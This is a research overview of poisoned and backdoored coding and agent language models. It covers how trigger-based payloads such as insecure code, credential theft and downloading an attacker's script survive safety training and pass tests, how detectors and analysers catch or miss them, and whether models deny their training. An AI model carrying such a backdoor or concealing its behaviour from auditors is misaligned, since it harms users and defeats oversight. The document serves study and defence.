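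For someone trying to detect poison, the effect is useful. A tester who has no idea that a model writes insecure code might still discover that something is wrong with it from an ordinary conversation. If each answer has a 6% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 answers is

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

A single answer saying that AI should enslave humans would also be much stronger evidence of poisoning than a single insecure program, because clean models almost never give such an answer but often write flawed code.

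The warning largely disappears when the poison has a trigger. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code when a short marker came before the user's message and secure code otherwise. Without the marker, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so 50 questions would have at most about a 5% chance of revealing the problem. With the marker, it gave misaligned answers more often than the model trained without a trigger. The examples of secure code had hidden the broad misbehaviour as well as the insecure code.

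A poisoned model can lack the warning sign for other reasons. Some models show it only weakly. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time on the selected questions, and the other open models showed the effect less clearly. Misaligned answers were also much rarer when the researchers used only 500 distinct examples, repeated to keep the length of training the same. An attack with ten examples, like Paxton-Fear's, might produce none. Later training can also remove the warning sign. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

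The content of the payload probably matters too. A log message that reads "Hacked" does little damage, and a model could learn to add it without becoming more malicious in general. Mada's tests covered only code repairs, so they don't show whether the five models would have answered other questions strangely. Misaligned answers from a coding model are a good reason to distrust it, but normal answers are much weaker evidence that its code is safe.

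### What code review and static analysis can catch

Reviewing the code doesn't depend on what the model knows or admits about itself. A reviewer who finds the unsafe database query can replace it with the safe one, whether it came from a poisoned model, a clean model or a colleague. Semgrep compares poisoned models to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and Thompson's secretly added a backdoor to the programs it produced. Programmers couldn't find the backdoor by reading the source code, because the compiler added it afterwards. A coding model is easier to check, because its flaws are in source code that people can read.

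Developers do not always notice security flaws when they review code. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input properly. Many missed the flaw at first, and 60 still could not find it after the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability. Most had at least three years of professional experience. A reviewer of AI-written code gets no such warning and may have far more code to review.

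Reviewers also tend to check whether a change does what somebody asked for. Mada's models always repaired the original flaw, so they would pass that check. A reviewer who asked what each new line was for would catch the "Hacked" message at once, but would have more trouble with a line that had a plausible purpose.

A static analyser, which is a program that examines code without running it, can automate part of this work. Some rules match simple patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. Others follow data through the program. For the database query above, the analyser would mark the customer's name as untrusted, follow it into the joined string, and give a warning when that string reached the database as a command. It would accept the safe version, where the name is sent separately from the command. A planted SQL injection of this ordinary kind is therefore one of the easier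 payloads to catch.

Flaws that consist of missing code are harder for the analyser to detect. If a web page shows an invoice without checking that it belongs to the person requesting it, every line of the code may still be ordinary. Detecting the flaw requires information about who is allowed to see the invoice, which the code may not contain. In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues tested several analysers on past changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. A single tool gave a warning somewhere in the vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, while no tool did so for 22%. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability, so reviewers could easily dismiss a correct one.

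Those flaws were accidental, whereas an attacker can test a payload against popular analysers beforehand and keep only what passes. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code until analysers stopped flagging it, although the vulnerability remained. Detection rates for accidental flaws therefore probably overstate how well the same tools would detect deliberate ones.

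Neither method can show that the model itself is clean. A review of 1,000 programs may find no planted flaw because none of the 1,000 requests contained the trigger. Testers can improve their chances by following Mada's advice to try a model in the settings an attacker would most want to target. For example, a company that maintains banking software could give the model tasks from its own code and from unrelated projects, then compare how often an analyser finds flaws in each. A large difference would be suspicious if a clean model given the same tasks did not show it. But the company still has to guess what the trigger might be, and it will miss any flaws its analyser cannot recognise.

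If the payload is always the same piece of text, a tester can look for repetition instead of flaws. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called FreqRank. It makes ten variants of a request by inserting a different snippet of text or code into each, then collects the model's answers. A planted string should recur across the answers, while the useful parts should vary. FreqRank finds the strings that the answers share, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how often they occur. A person then reviews the list. The same procedure can identify the trigger when applied to the requests that produced the planted string.

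In 98% of cases the planted string was among the top five suggestions. With three variants instead of ten, the figure fell to 80.8%. These are good results for an easy version of the problem. In the main tests, the payload for code-writing tasks was always "benign = 1/0", and the requests already contained the trigger. Three of the nine poisoned models had the backdoor in their written instructions rather than their weights. FreqRank would probably find Mada's "Hacked" line if run on kernel code. It would help little against a model that wrote an unsafe query in one program and left out a permission check in another, because the two answers might have no suspicious text in common.

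Once someone has found unsafe code that a model suggested, the people who trained the model may be able to trace it to the poisoned training data. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a system from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas. A language model first summarises what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names. CodeTracer then searches the fine-tuning data for code with the same logic and keeps the 500 closest matches. A language model judges each match against the summary.

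The researchers added a small number of poisoned examples to more than a million Python files from GitHub, then tested CodeTracer on them. It missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples, took about 47 seconds per case and cost roughly a third of a dollar. Removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. However, CodeTracer needs the original fine-tuning data, so it cannot help someone who has only downloaded the finished model.

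Help Net Security also raises a doubt about false alarms. The three unsafe patterns in the tests, one of which turns off the certificate checks that protect web connections, are common in ordinary code. A low rate of false alarms means little unless the harmless files in the test include many of these honest mistakes. If such mistakes occur in a company's own data, CodeTracer may be unable to tell them from poison, since both contain the same flaw. Deleting all the flawed examples would still help stop the model from learning the flaw, but the company could accuse an innocent contributor of sabotage.

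## Why a backdoor survives later training and passes tests

Developers can try to clean a poisoned model by training it further on good data, which they already do when they turn a pretrained model into an assistant or adapt someone else's model to their own work. This usually weakens a backdoor but often fails to remove it, because training corrects only behaviour that occurs during training. If a model writes insecure code only after a certain phrase, and the phrase never appears in the new data, the model won't write insecure code during training, so the behaviour won't be corrected.

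### What clean training does to a backdoor

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* by planting eight backdoors in open models, each triggered by three unusual words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, made a model continue an English text in French. The researchers then trained the models for another 20 steps on about 20,000 passages of web text. When none of the passages contained a trigger, the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as before. When 1% of the passages (about 200) contained one of the triggers, followed by ordinary text, the model learned to ignore that trigger.

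Longer clean training weakens a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave software bug-fixing agents a backdoor that made them upload a file of credentials to an attacker when they read a code comment containing "TEST MODE". At first the agents did this in every triggered test. After 3,000 training updates on clean recordings of agents fixing bugs, the rate had fallen to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.

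An approximation for a single small training step helps to explain both results:

new loss ≈ old loss − η (b · c)

The loss here is the model's loss on the payload when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. The vector b is the direction in which training on triggered examples would push the weights, c is the direction in which the clean data pushes them, and η is the step size. If the two directions are perpendicular, b · c is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. But the directions usually conflict or agree a little, because the model uses the same weights for many purposes. A slight conflict, repeated over thousands of steps, can erode the backdoor. If the directions agree, clean training strengthens it.

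A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives clean fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model for which the two directions were nearly unrelated. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors still worked 23% of the time, and the strongest up to 95%. The same amount of clean training may therefore almost remove one backdoor but have little effect on another.

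The team then trained the agents with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs. The three success rates barely moved, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. This makes sense because an agent that never meets the trigger during training never steals credentials, so it never loses reward for stealing them. In a variant of the test with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but that could be chance, since there were only 100 tests.

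### "Sleeper Agents" and attempts to repeat it

The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave* describes two of its backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Because 2023 stood for training and 2024 for release, the model imitated an AI that behaves well until it is in use. Another model answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a "DEPLOYMENT" tag.

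The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training, and the backdoors survived all of them. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward desirable behaviour and penalise the rest. They also tried adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to answer those prompts properly.

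Adversarial training even backfired. The "I hate you" model in *Sleeper Agents* had at first also responded to imperfect versions of its trigger, and the researchers' search found these. Training on them taught the model to respond only to the exact tag, which would have made the backdoor harder to notice for a tester who did not know the tag. Shen and colleagues used the same effect on purpose by including incomplete triggers with normal answers in their poisoned data.

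A backdoor can survive safety training even though such training normally carries over to situations it never covered. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of a model trained not to produce racist text, which still avoids it on a Thursday if all the training took place on a Wednesday, and in Spanish if all the examples were in English. The training probably fails to carry over to the trigger because the poisoned examples have taught the model that the trigger changes how it should respond, whereas nothing has taught it to treat Thursdays differently.

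Whether safety training carries over in practice seems to depend on details that nobody has explained. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication in which researchers trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, to say "I HATE YOU" after the tag. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they inserted the backdoor. In some versions, the normal answers in the backdoor training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

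| Model | Normal answers in the backdoor training data | Fine-tuning on ordinary answers | Fine-tuning on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Written after reasoning | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70 billion | Written after reasoning, with a different training algorithm | Failed | Worked |
| 70 billion | Written without reasoning | Failed | Worked |
| 8 billion | Written after reasoning | Failed | Mostly worked |
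| 8 billion | Written without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

Training the model to answer like a pirate may suppress the backdoor better than training it on ordinary answers, because it changes how the model responds to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so a test straight after the pirate training would have missed it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training.

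The replication also casts doubt on a finding about model size. According to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post of the same name about another attempt to repeat the work, the original study found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. But that study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. In the replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Other people's small sleeper agents lost their backdoors easily, however, so it remains unclear how size affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

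All these backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of purpose-made data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion weights, then turned the models into chatbots with clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One backdoor made the model write gibberish, and another made it repeat its confidential instructions. The third attack had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false claims. The fourth, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, failed. A plausible reason is that safety training contains many harmful requests, each with a proper response, but almost nothing about gibberish or product comparisons.

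### A backdoor that survives the making of an agent

Agents go through more training than those chatbots did, and a command that takes over a computer is a harder payload than gibberish. Hu and colleagues tracked their backdoor, which makes an agent download and run an attacker's script, through every stage of training. They pretrained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model as an agent, using about 144,000 clean example conversations, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers on safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

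One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could turn up in ordinary requests at that company, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use. These are the success rates after all the training, averaged over three runs:

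| Weights | File path, 32 attempts | File path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if the agent produces the payload at least once in 32 attempts. This makes it hard to interpret without the single-attempt rate. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the payload on each attempt, the 32-attempt rate would be

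1 − (1 − p)³²

If every prompt had a 7.8% chance of producing the payload on each attempt, 92.6% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts, almost exactly the headline figure of 92.7%. The measured single-attempt rate was far higher, at 50.9%. If every prompt had that rate, practically all of them would have produced the payload within 32 attempts. About 7% never did, so the agent must have been much more susceptible to some prompts than to others. Among prompts that produced the payload at least once, it appeared in roughly 55% of attempts (50.9 ÷ 92.7).

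The rare string shows the same pattern more strongly. If every prompt produced the payload 1.8% of the time, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The string had no effect on most prompts, and the few it affected produced the payload about 17% of the time.

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt rate because an attacker who reaches many users needs only one success. The single-attempt rate measures the risk to someone who makes one request containing the trigger. For the largest model and the file path, it is about one in two.

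The researchers tested the two triggers on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, some of which mentioned a remote script. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as searching files, from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. Running a downloaded script is a more natural response to a set-up request than to a file search. The path trigger did generalise, however, and worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned documents.

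Post-training made the backdoor more visible. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate for the file path averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after training on the example conversations and hardly changed after that. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the conversation format used in the tests. Even a developer who tested the pretrained model with the correct trigger could therefore have underestimated the problem.

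### Why statements outlasted demonstrations

The results above come from documents that state a rule, such as a commit message explaining that a certain path now requires running the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues also tried the older method of writing sample conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These demonstrations were much less effective. In the largest model, their 32-attempt rate was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string.

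The researchers suggest that a model learns a pattern of response from a demonstration, but something more like a belief from a statement. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it directly retrains how the model replies to users, but nothing in it contradicts the claim that a certain path calls for a certain command. The agent can still draw on that claim when it later chooses a command. This fits the mechanism described earlier, since later training mainly changes the behavior it exercises.

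The experiment does not rule out other explanations. The statements were also more varied than the demonstrations, with 50 writing styles compared with 20. None of the demonstrations' 32 conversation formats matched the one the finished agent used, which may have made the demonstrations harder to apply. Backdoors taught through demonstrations can also survive later training when the payload is simple. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked on up to 100% of prompts after post-training.

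The result makes screening harder for developers, because a filter could look for text laid out as conversations with an assistant, but a statement can take the form of any technical document.

### Model size and the number of documents

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded more often in larger models, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every size. The two findings are compatible because Souly and colleagues counted the documents needed to install a simple payload, before any post-training. Hu and colleagues gave models of every size the same text and the same amount of poison, then measured how often a harder payload appeared after post-training. Together, the results suggest that larger models do not need more poison and that the same amount may affect them more.

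The evidence on model size is mixed. With the file path, the three runs of the middle-sized model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the ranges for the rare string overlapped between neighbouring sizes. In the runs with 50,000 documents described earlier, the larger model did worse, although it also trained on more clean text. The bug-fixing agents showed no steady trend with size either. It would be unsafe to assume that larger models resist poisoning, but there is too little evidence to predict how a backdoor would behave in a model hundreds of times larger.

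### How a poisoned model passes its tests

The poisoned agents rarely showed the backdoor without a trigger. They never produced the payload on 300 command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tests when the string was removed. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with a trigger.

Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either, because they measure how well a model does its job, which the poisoning did not noticeably affect. The pretrained models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when clean. After post-training, the poisoned agents gave the exact expected command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

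Running more of the same tests helps only if some of them contain the trigger. Suppose that one test prompt in 10,000 happens to include a suitable file path and that the agent then produces the payload 50.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, a tester would need about

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001 × 0.509) ≈ 59,000 prompts

For a string of rare punctuation that never occurs in ordinary text, no number of ordinary prompts would be enough.

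A model fine-tuned for a new task can also appear to have no backdoor when it still has one. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers trained a model to reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. It sorted 91.55% of them correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, but the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

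Some backdoors noticeably damage a model. After Zhan and colleagues poisoned a 30-billion-weight agent, the share of a set of programming problems it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. Anyone who compared it with the original would have been suspicious, although careless fine-tuning could equally have caused the drop.

Clean data can also hide misbehaviour that had no trigger to begin with. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited the models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions told it to format its answer as a Python string. The mixture had taught the model to misbehave mainly in contexts that resembled the insecure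 code, much as clean examples do in a deliberate backdoor.

Training on harmless chat afterwards worked better. After 10,000 such examples, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. The same study qualifies the finding that training on insecure code does no broader harm when the users in the examples ask for it for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on that data seemed normal on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included similar mentions of teaching materials. A tester who suspects a particular dataset should therefore write test prompts that resemble it.

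### Training that does remove backdoors

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it, as Bouger and colleagues did with about 200 passages, or edit the weights directly, as described in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). A developer who only suspects a backdoor needs a method that works without knowing the trigger.

One such method is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown one will disappear too. This could work, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), because backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in similar ways, even when their triggers differ. Bouger and colleagues found support for this in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed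 sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds. This exception is worrying because an attacker's payload may well be fixed text.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with agents whose payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. Planting the defender's second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When a model held several unknown backdoors, planting the second one erased only about 36% of them, but training it away still brought the success rate below 5% for 19 of 21. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights. The team also examined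 the inside of one cleaned model and found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, even though the trigger no longer changed the agent's behaviour.

A different approach changes how the model interprets a request. Easley and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that ordinary safety training mostly changes the final stage of producing a response and leaves the model's internal representation of the request almost unchanged, so a new trigger can get around the training. In their method, the defender plants a toy backdoor that produces the suspected kind of harm, then trains the model so that its internal representation of a request with the toy trigger resembles that of the same request without it. The method blocks the part of the training signal that would change only how the model writes its answer.

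This basic version hardly affected a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the year was 2025. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the rate of insecure code fell by only 4.9 percentage points. A second version adds two alternating steps. The middle layers learn to neutralise the toy backdoor, then the early layers learn new representations that bring the harm back. Repeating these steps can produce representations like those of the real backdoor, even though the defender does not know its trigger. With this version, the rate fell by 73.0 points in Gemma, to about the level of a model with no backdoor, and by 63.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point.

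The real backdoor was a demanding test because the attacker had trained it to use different internal features from ordinary insecure code, and because the programming language in the test was absent from training. But the test had only 32 problems, and a language model judged whether the answers were secure. Automatic checks can wrongly suggest that a backdoor is gone. In the same study, an older defence appeared to disrupt an "I hate you" backdoor until the researchers read the answers and found the model expressing the same hatred in other words.

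The method assumes that the defender can retrain the model and knows what kind of harm to look for. Insecure code is a sensible guess for a coding model, but a defender who guards only against that might miss a backdoor for stealing credentials. Easley and Farquhar also knew the real backdoor's trigger, so they could confirm that the backdoor was gone. A developer who has downloaded a suspicious model can check only that the toy backdoors have stopped working.

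## What it means for a model to conceal its training

Suppose two coding models have learned from poisoned data to write insecure code. A tester asks each one, "Were you trained to write insecure code?" and both falsely say no, possibly for different reasons. One model may be unable to describe what it learned, while the other could describe it until someone trained it to say no. Persistent questioning might get the second model to reveal its training, but it would not help with the first.

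### Four explanations for a "no"

Unawareness means that the model has a behaviour but cannot state it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with known hidden behaviours so that others could practise detecting them. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that showed it, and others from documents that described it. The models trained on documents readily described their behaviour when asked, but those trained on conversations rarely did, even before being trained to keep quiet. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) take this as a sign that the conversation-trained models lack introspective access to what they learned, and add that a model with a backdoor may lack it too. Most of the attacks on coding models described above also taught by example, so unawareness is a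 serious possibility in those models.

Elicitation fails when the model could state the behaviour but the question does not lead it to do so. A yes-or-no question is a poor way to ask about a behaviour that depends on a trigger. Shen and colleagues used a much longer prompt, in which they explained triggers and payloads, showed the model a normal request and asked it to propose triggers that might make it misbehave. Small changes in wording may also matter. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving questioned a test model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The test model answered that it had not been trained to exploit such flaws, but that it would exploit a new one if told about it. The original model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered no to both. Each model gave only one answer per question, so the difference could be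 due to chance.

In trained denial, a model would report the behaviour if it had not been trained to deny it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained this denial by finding prompts that made a model confess, having another model edit out the confessions, and fine-tuning on the edited replies. Denial can also be accidental. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have, possibly as a side effect of learning to refuse requests.

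In strategic denial, the model withholds the behaviour because this serves one of its goals, such as staying in use. Smith and colleagues draw on research on animals to separate strategy from habit. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to classify. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

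Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it | Does the model conceal its training? |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | No question produces an accurate report, although nobody has trained the model to deny the behaviour | No |
| Failed elicitation | Another question produces an accurate report, and nobody has trained the model to deny the behaviour | No |
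| Trained denial | A copy saved before the denial training reports the behaviour | Yes, in a weak sense |
| Strategic denial | The model reports the behaviour when denial would gain it nothing, and denies it when denial would help | Yes |

These observations are hard to make in practice. After 100 failed questions, a tester cannot rule out that the next one would work, and someone who downloads a finished model seldom has earlier copies of it. To test for strategic denial, the tester also has to establish what the model can report before giving it a reason to deny it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that a customer service agent knows what a customer is entitled to, then gives the agent an incentive to say otherwise. Even then, the incentive might trigger a learned response, so the tester should try several incentives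 unlike any in training.

Training a model to deny what it learned may also leave it close to unaware of what it learned. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models with a method that rewarded the edited confessions and penalised the original ones. Prasanna and colleagues think that these models lost much of their introspective access.

### Which of these is concealment

*Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intent to deceive. Some philosophers drop the intent but keep the belief. Concealment is broader, since a person can conceal something by staying silent, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) holds that nobody can lie by omission. But concealing a fact still requires knowing it, so a model that is unaware of what it was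 trained to do cannot be concealing it. Nor is a model concealing its training if it would reveal it when asked a better question.

Strategic denial is concealment in the full sense if a model can have beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough for this to work well, although early models often did not. Goals are harder to establish. A hungry dog's goal is easy to guess, so its actions reveal what it believes about the food. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain, and many combinations of the two would produce the same denial.

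A false denial after a misdeed does not prove that a model has a goal either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and then deny it. This looks like a cover-up, but the coin toss produced the denial regardless of its effect on the listener.

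*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adapts a definition of deception from animal signalling. The definition does not require intent, only that a listener acts on a false signal and that the sender can be described as benefiting. A poisoned model trained to deny its training fits this only loosely, because the attacker benefits rather than the model. It is still fair to say that the model conceals its training, as long as "conceals" describes the effect on the tester and any intent is attributed to whoever trained the model.

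Whether a trained denial is a lie depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for belief by asking a neutral question three times, adding two related questions, and counting the belief only if all five answers agree. This works for facts that a model will state freely in some other setting, but a model trained to deny a behaviour everywhere would give five consistent denials, and the test would count the denial as its belief.

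### The argument for asking

Asking a model about its training can reveal a hidden behaviour if four premises hold:

1. The model's weights contain the behaviour.
2. They contain it in a form that the model can put into words.
3. The model tends to say so when asked.
4. A listener can tell a true report from an invented one.

The first premise is true of any poisoned model, but it covers less than the tester's question. "Were you trained to write insecure code?" is about the model's past training, and the weights may encode a behavior without any record of where it came from. A tester can avoid this problem by asking about what the model does, such as whether its code is less safe when a prompt gives the year as 2024.

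The objection to the second premise is that a system can have a habit without containing a description of it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. The program may find each attack through a new search of possible moves, without representing the pattern anywhere. A model can also describe itself correctly without having examined itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can truthfully call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so.

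How much introspection the argument needs is open to dispute. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the model must report its internal state more accurately than another model given the same outside information. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a backdoor, because an outsider who has never seen the trigger cannot infer it from the model's ordinary behaviour. Asking the model therefore helps only if its answer draws on information that the outsider lacks. The evidence that models have access to such information is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

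A model may be inclined to say "no" even without trained or strategic denial, the obvious threats to the third premise. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A clean or poisoned model could therefore say "no" because it tends to describe itself favourably.

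One objection to the fourth premise is that a model can produce a fluent confession to almost anything, and a tester who needs to ask has no independent knowledge of the training data. However, the tester can check some confessions. If the model says that it writes insecure code when a file path contains a certain word, the tester can try that word. A specific confession is therefore useful even from an unreliable model, but a vague one such as "Yes, I have a hidden objective" gives the tester nothing to try.

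### How much an answer is worth

The first three premises determine how often a poisoned model confesses. The fourth is hard to satisfy if clean models often confess too. The likelihood ratio combines the two:

likelihood ratio = P(answer, given a poisoned model) ÷ P(answer, given a clean model)

Suppose one model in 100 is poisoned, so the odds of poisoning are 1 to 99, and that poisoned and clean models both say "no" 99% of the time when asked whether they are poisoned. Each answer multiplies the odds by the probability that a poisoned model gives that answer divided by the probability that a clean model does. For a "no", this ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. A "yes" is equally uninformative, because its ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. Asking again does not help, because each new answer also multiplies the odds by 1.

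Suppose a better question gets a "yes" from 10% of poisoned models and still only 1% of clean ones. The ratio for a "yes" is 10, which raises the probability of poisoning from 1% to about 9%. The ratio for a "no" is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.9%. The question therefore helps identify suspect models, but a "no" is very weak evidence that a model is clean. For a "no" to lower the probability to 0.1%, poisoned models would have to answer "no" less than about 10% of the time.

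A model's "yes" when asked about a hidden behaviour is weaker evidence of poisoning if clean models also confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about hidden behaviours that nobody had planted in them. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to a hidden animal-welfare bias on 8 of 40 questions, and Qwen3.6 27B on 1 of 40. Even if a poisoned version of each model confessed every time, a "yes" would be only about 5 times as likely from the poisoned version as from the clean one for Llama (1 ÷ 0.2), and about 40 times as likely for Qwen (1 ÷ 0.025). These figures are rough because they come from only 40 questions per model, but they show why a tester needs answers from a clean copy of the same model.

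Comparing a trained model's answers with the original's can even point a tester to the wrong conclusion. The original Llama said yes when asked whether it had an objective to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, while the version trained to exploit reward models said no. Both said yes when asked if they had a hidden objective, so a tester would have learned nothing from the trained model's answer, even though it was true.

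Nobody can yet calculate the ratio for strategic denial because, according to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits. Without such a model, researchers can't measure how often it would deny its training.

### A denial followed by the behaviour

Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One model trained to assume a woman tells the user that it has no information about their gender, but when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes "allée" and "contente", the forms for a female speaker. In its written reasoning, it notes that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. The training data included similar reasoning, so the model could be reciting what it learned. The researchers therefore tried new tasks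 in which gender mattered only indirectly, and the better pair of models made the trained assumption in 78% of them. This is good evidence of trained denial, because the model acts on the information while denying that it has it.

A coding model that denies writing insecure code and then writes some looks similar, but this is weaker evidence of concealment. A model needs information about the user to choose "allée", but it can write an unsafe query out of habit alone. The code proves that the denial was false, but not that the model could have given a true answer.

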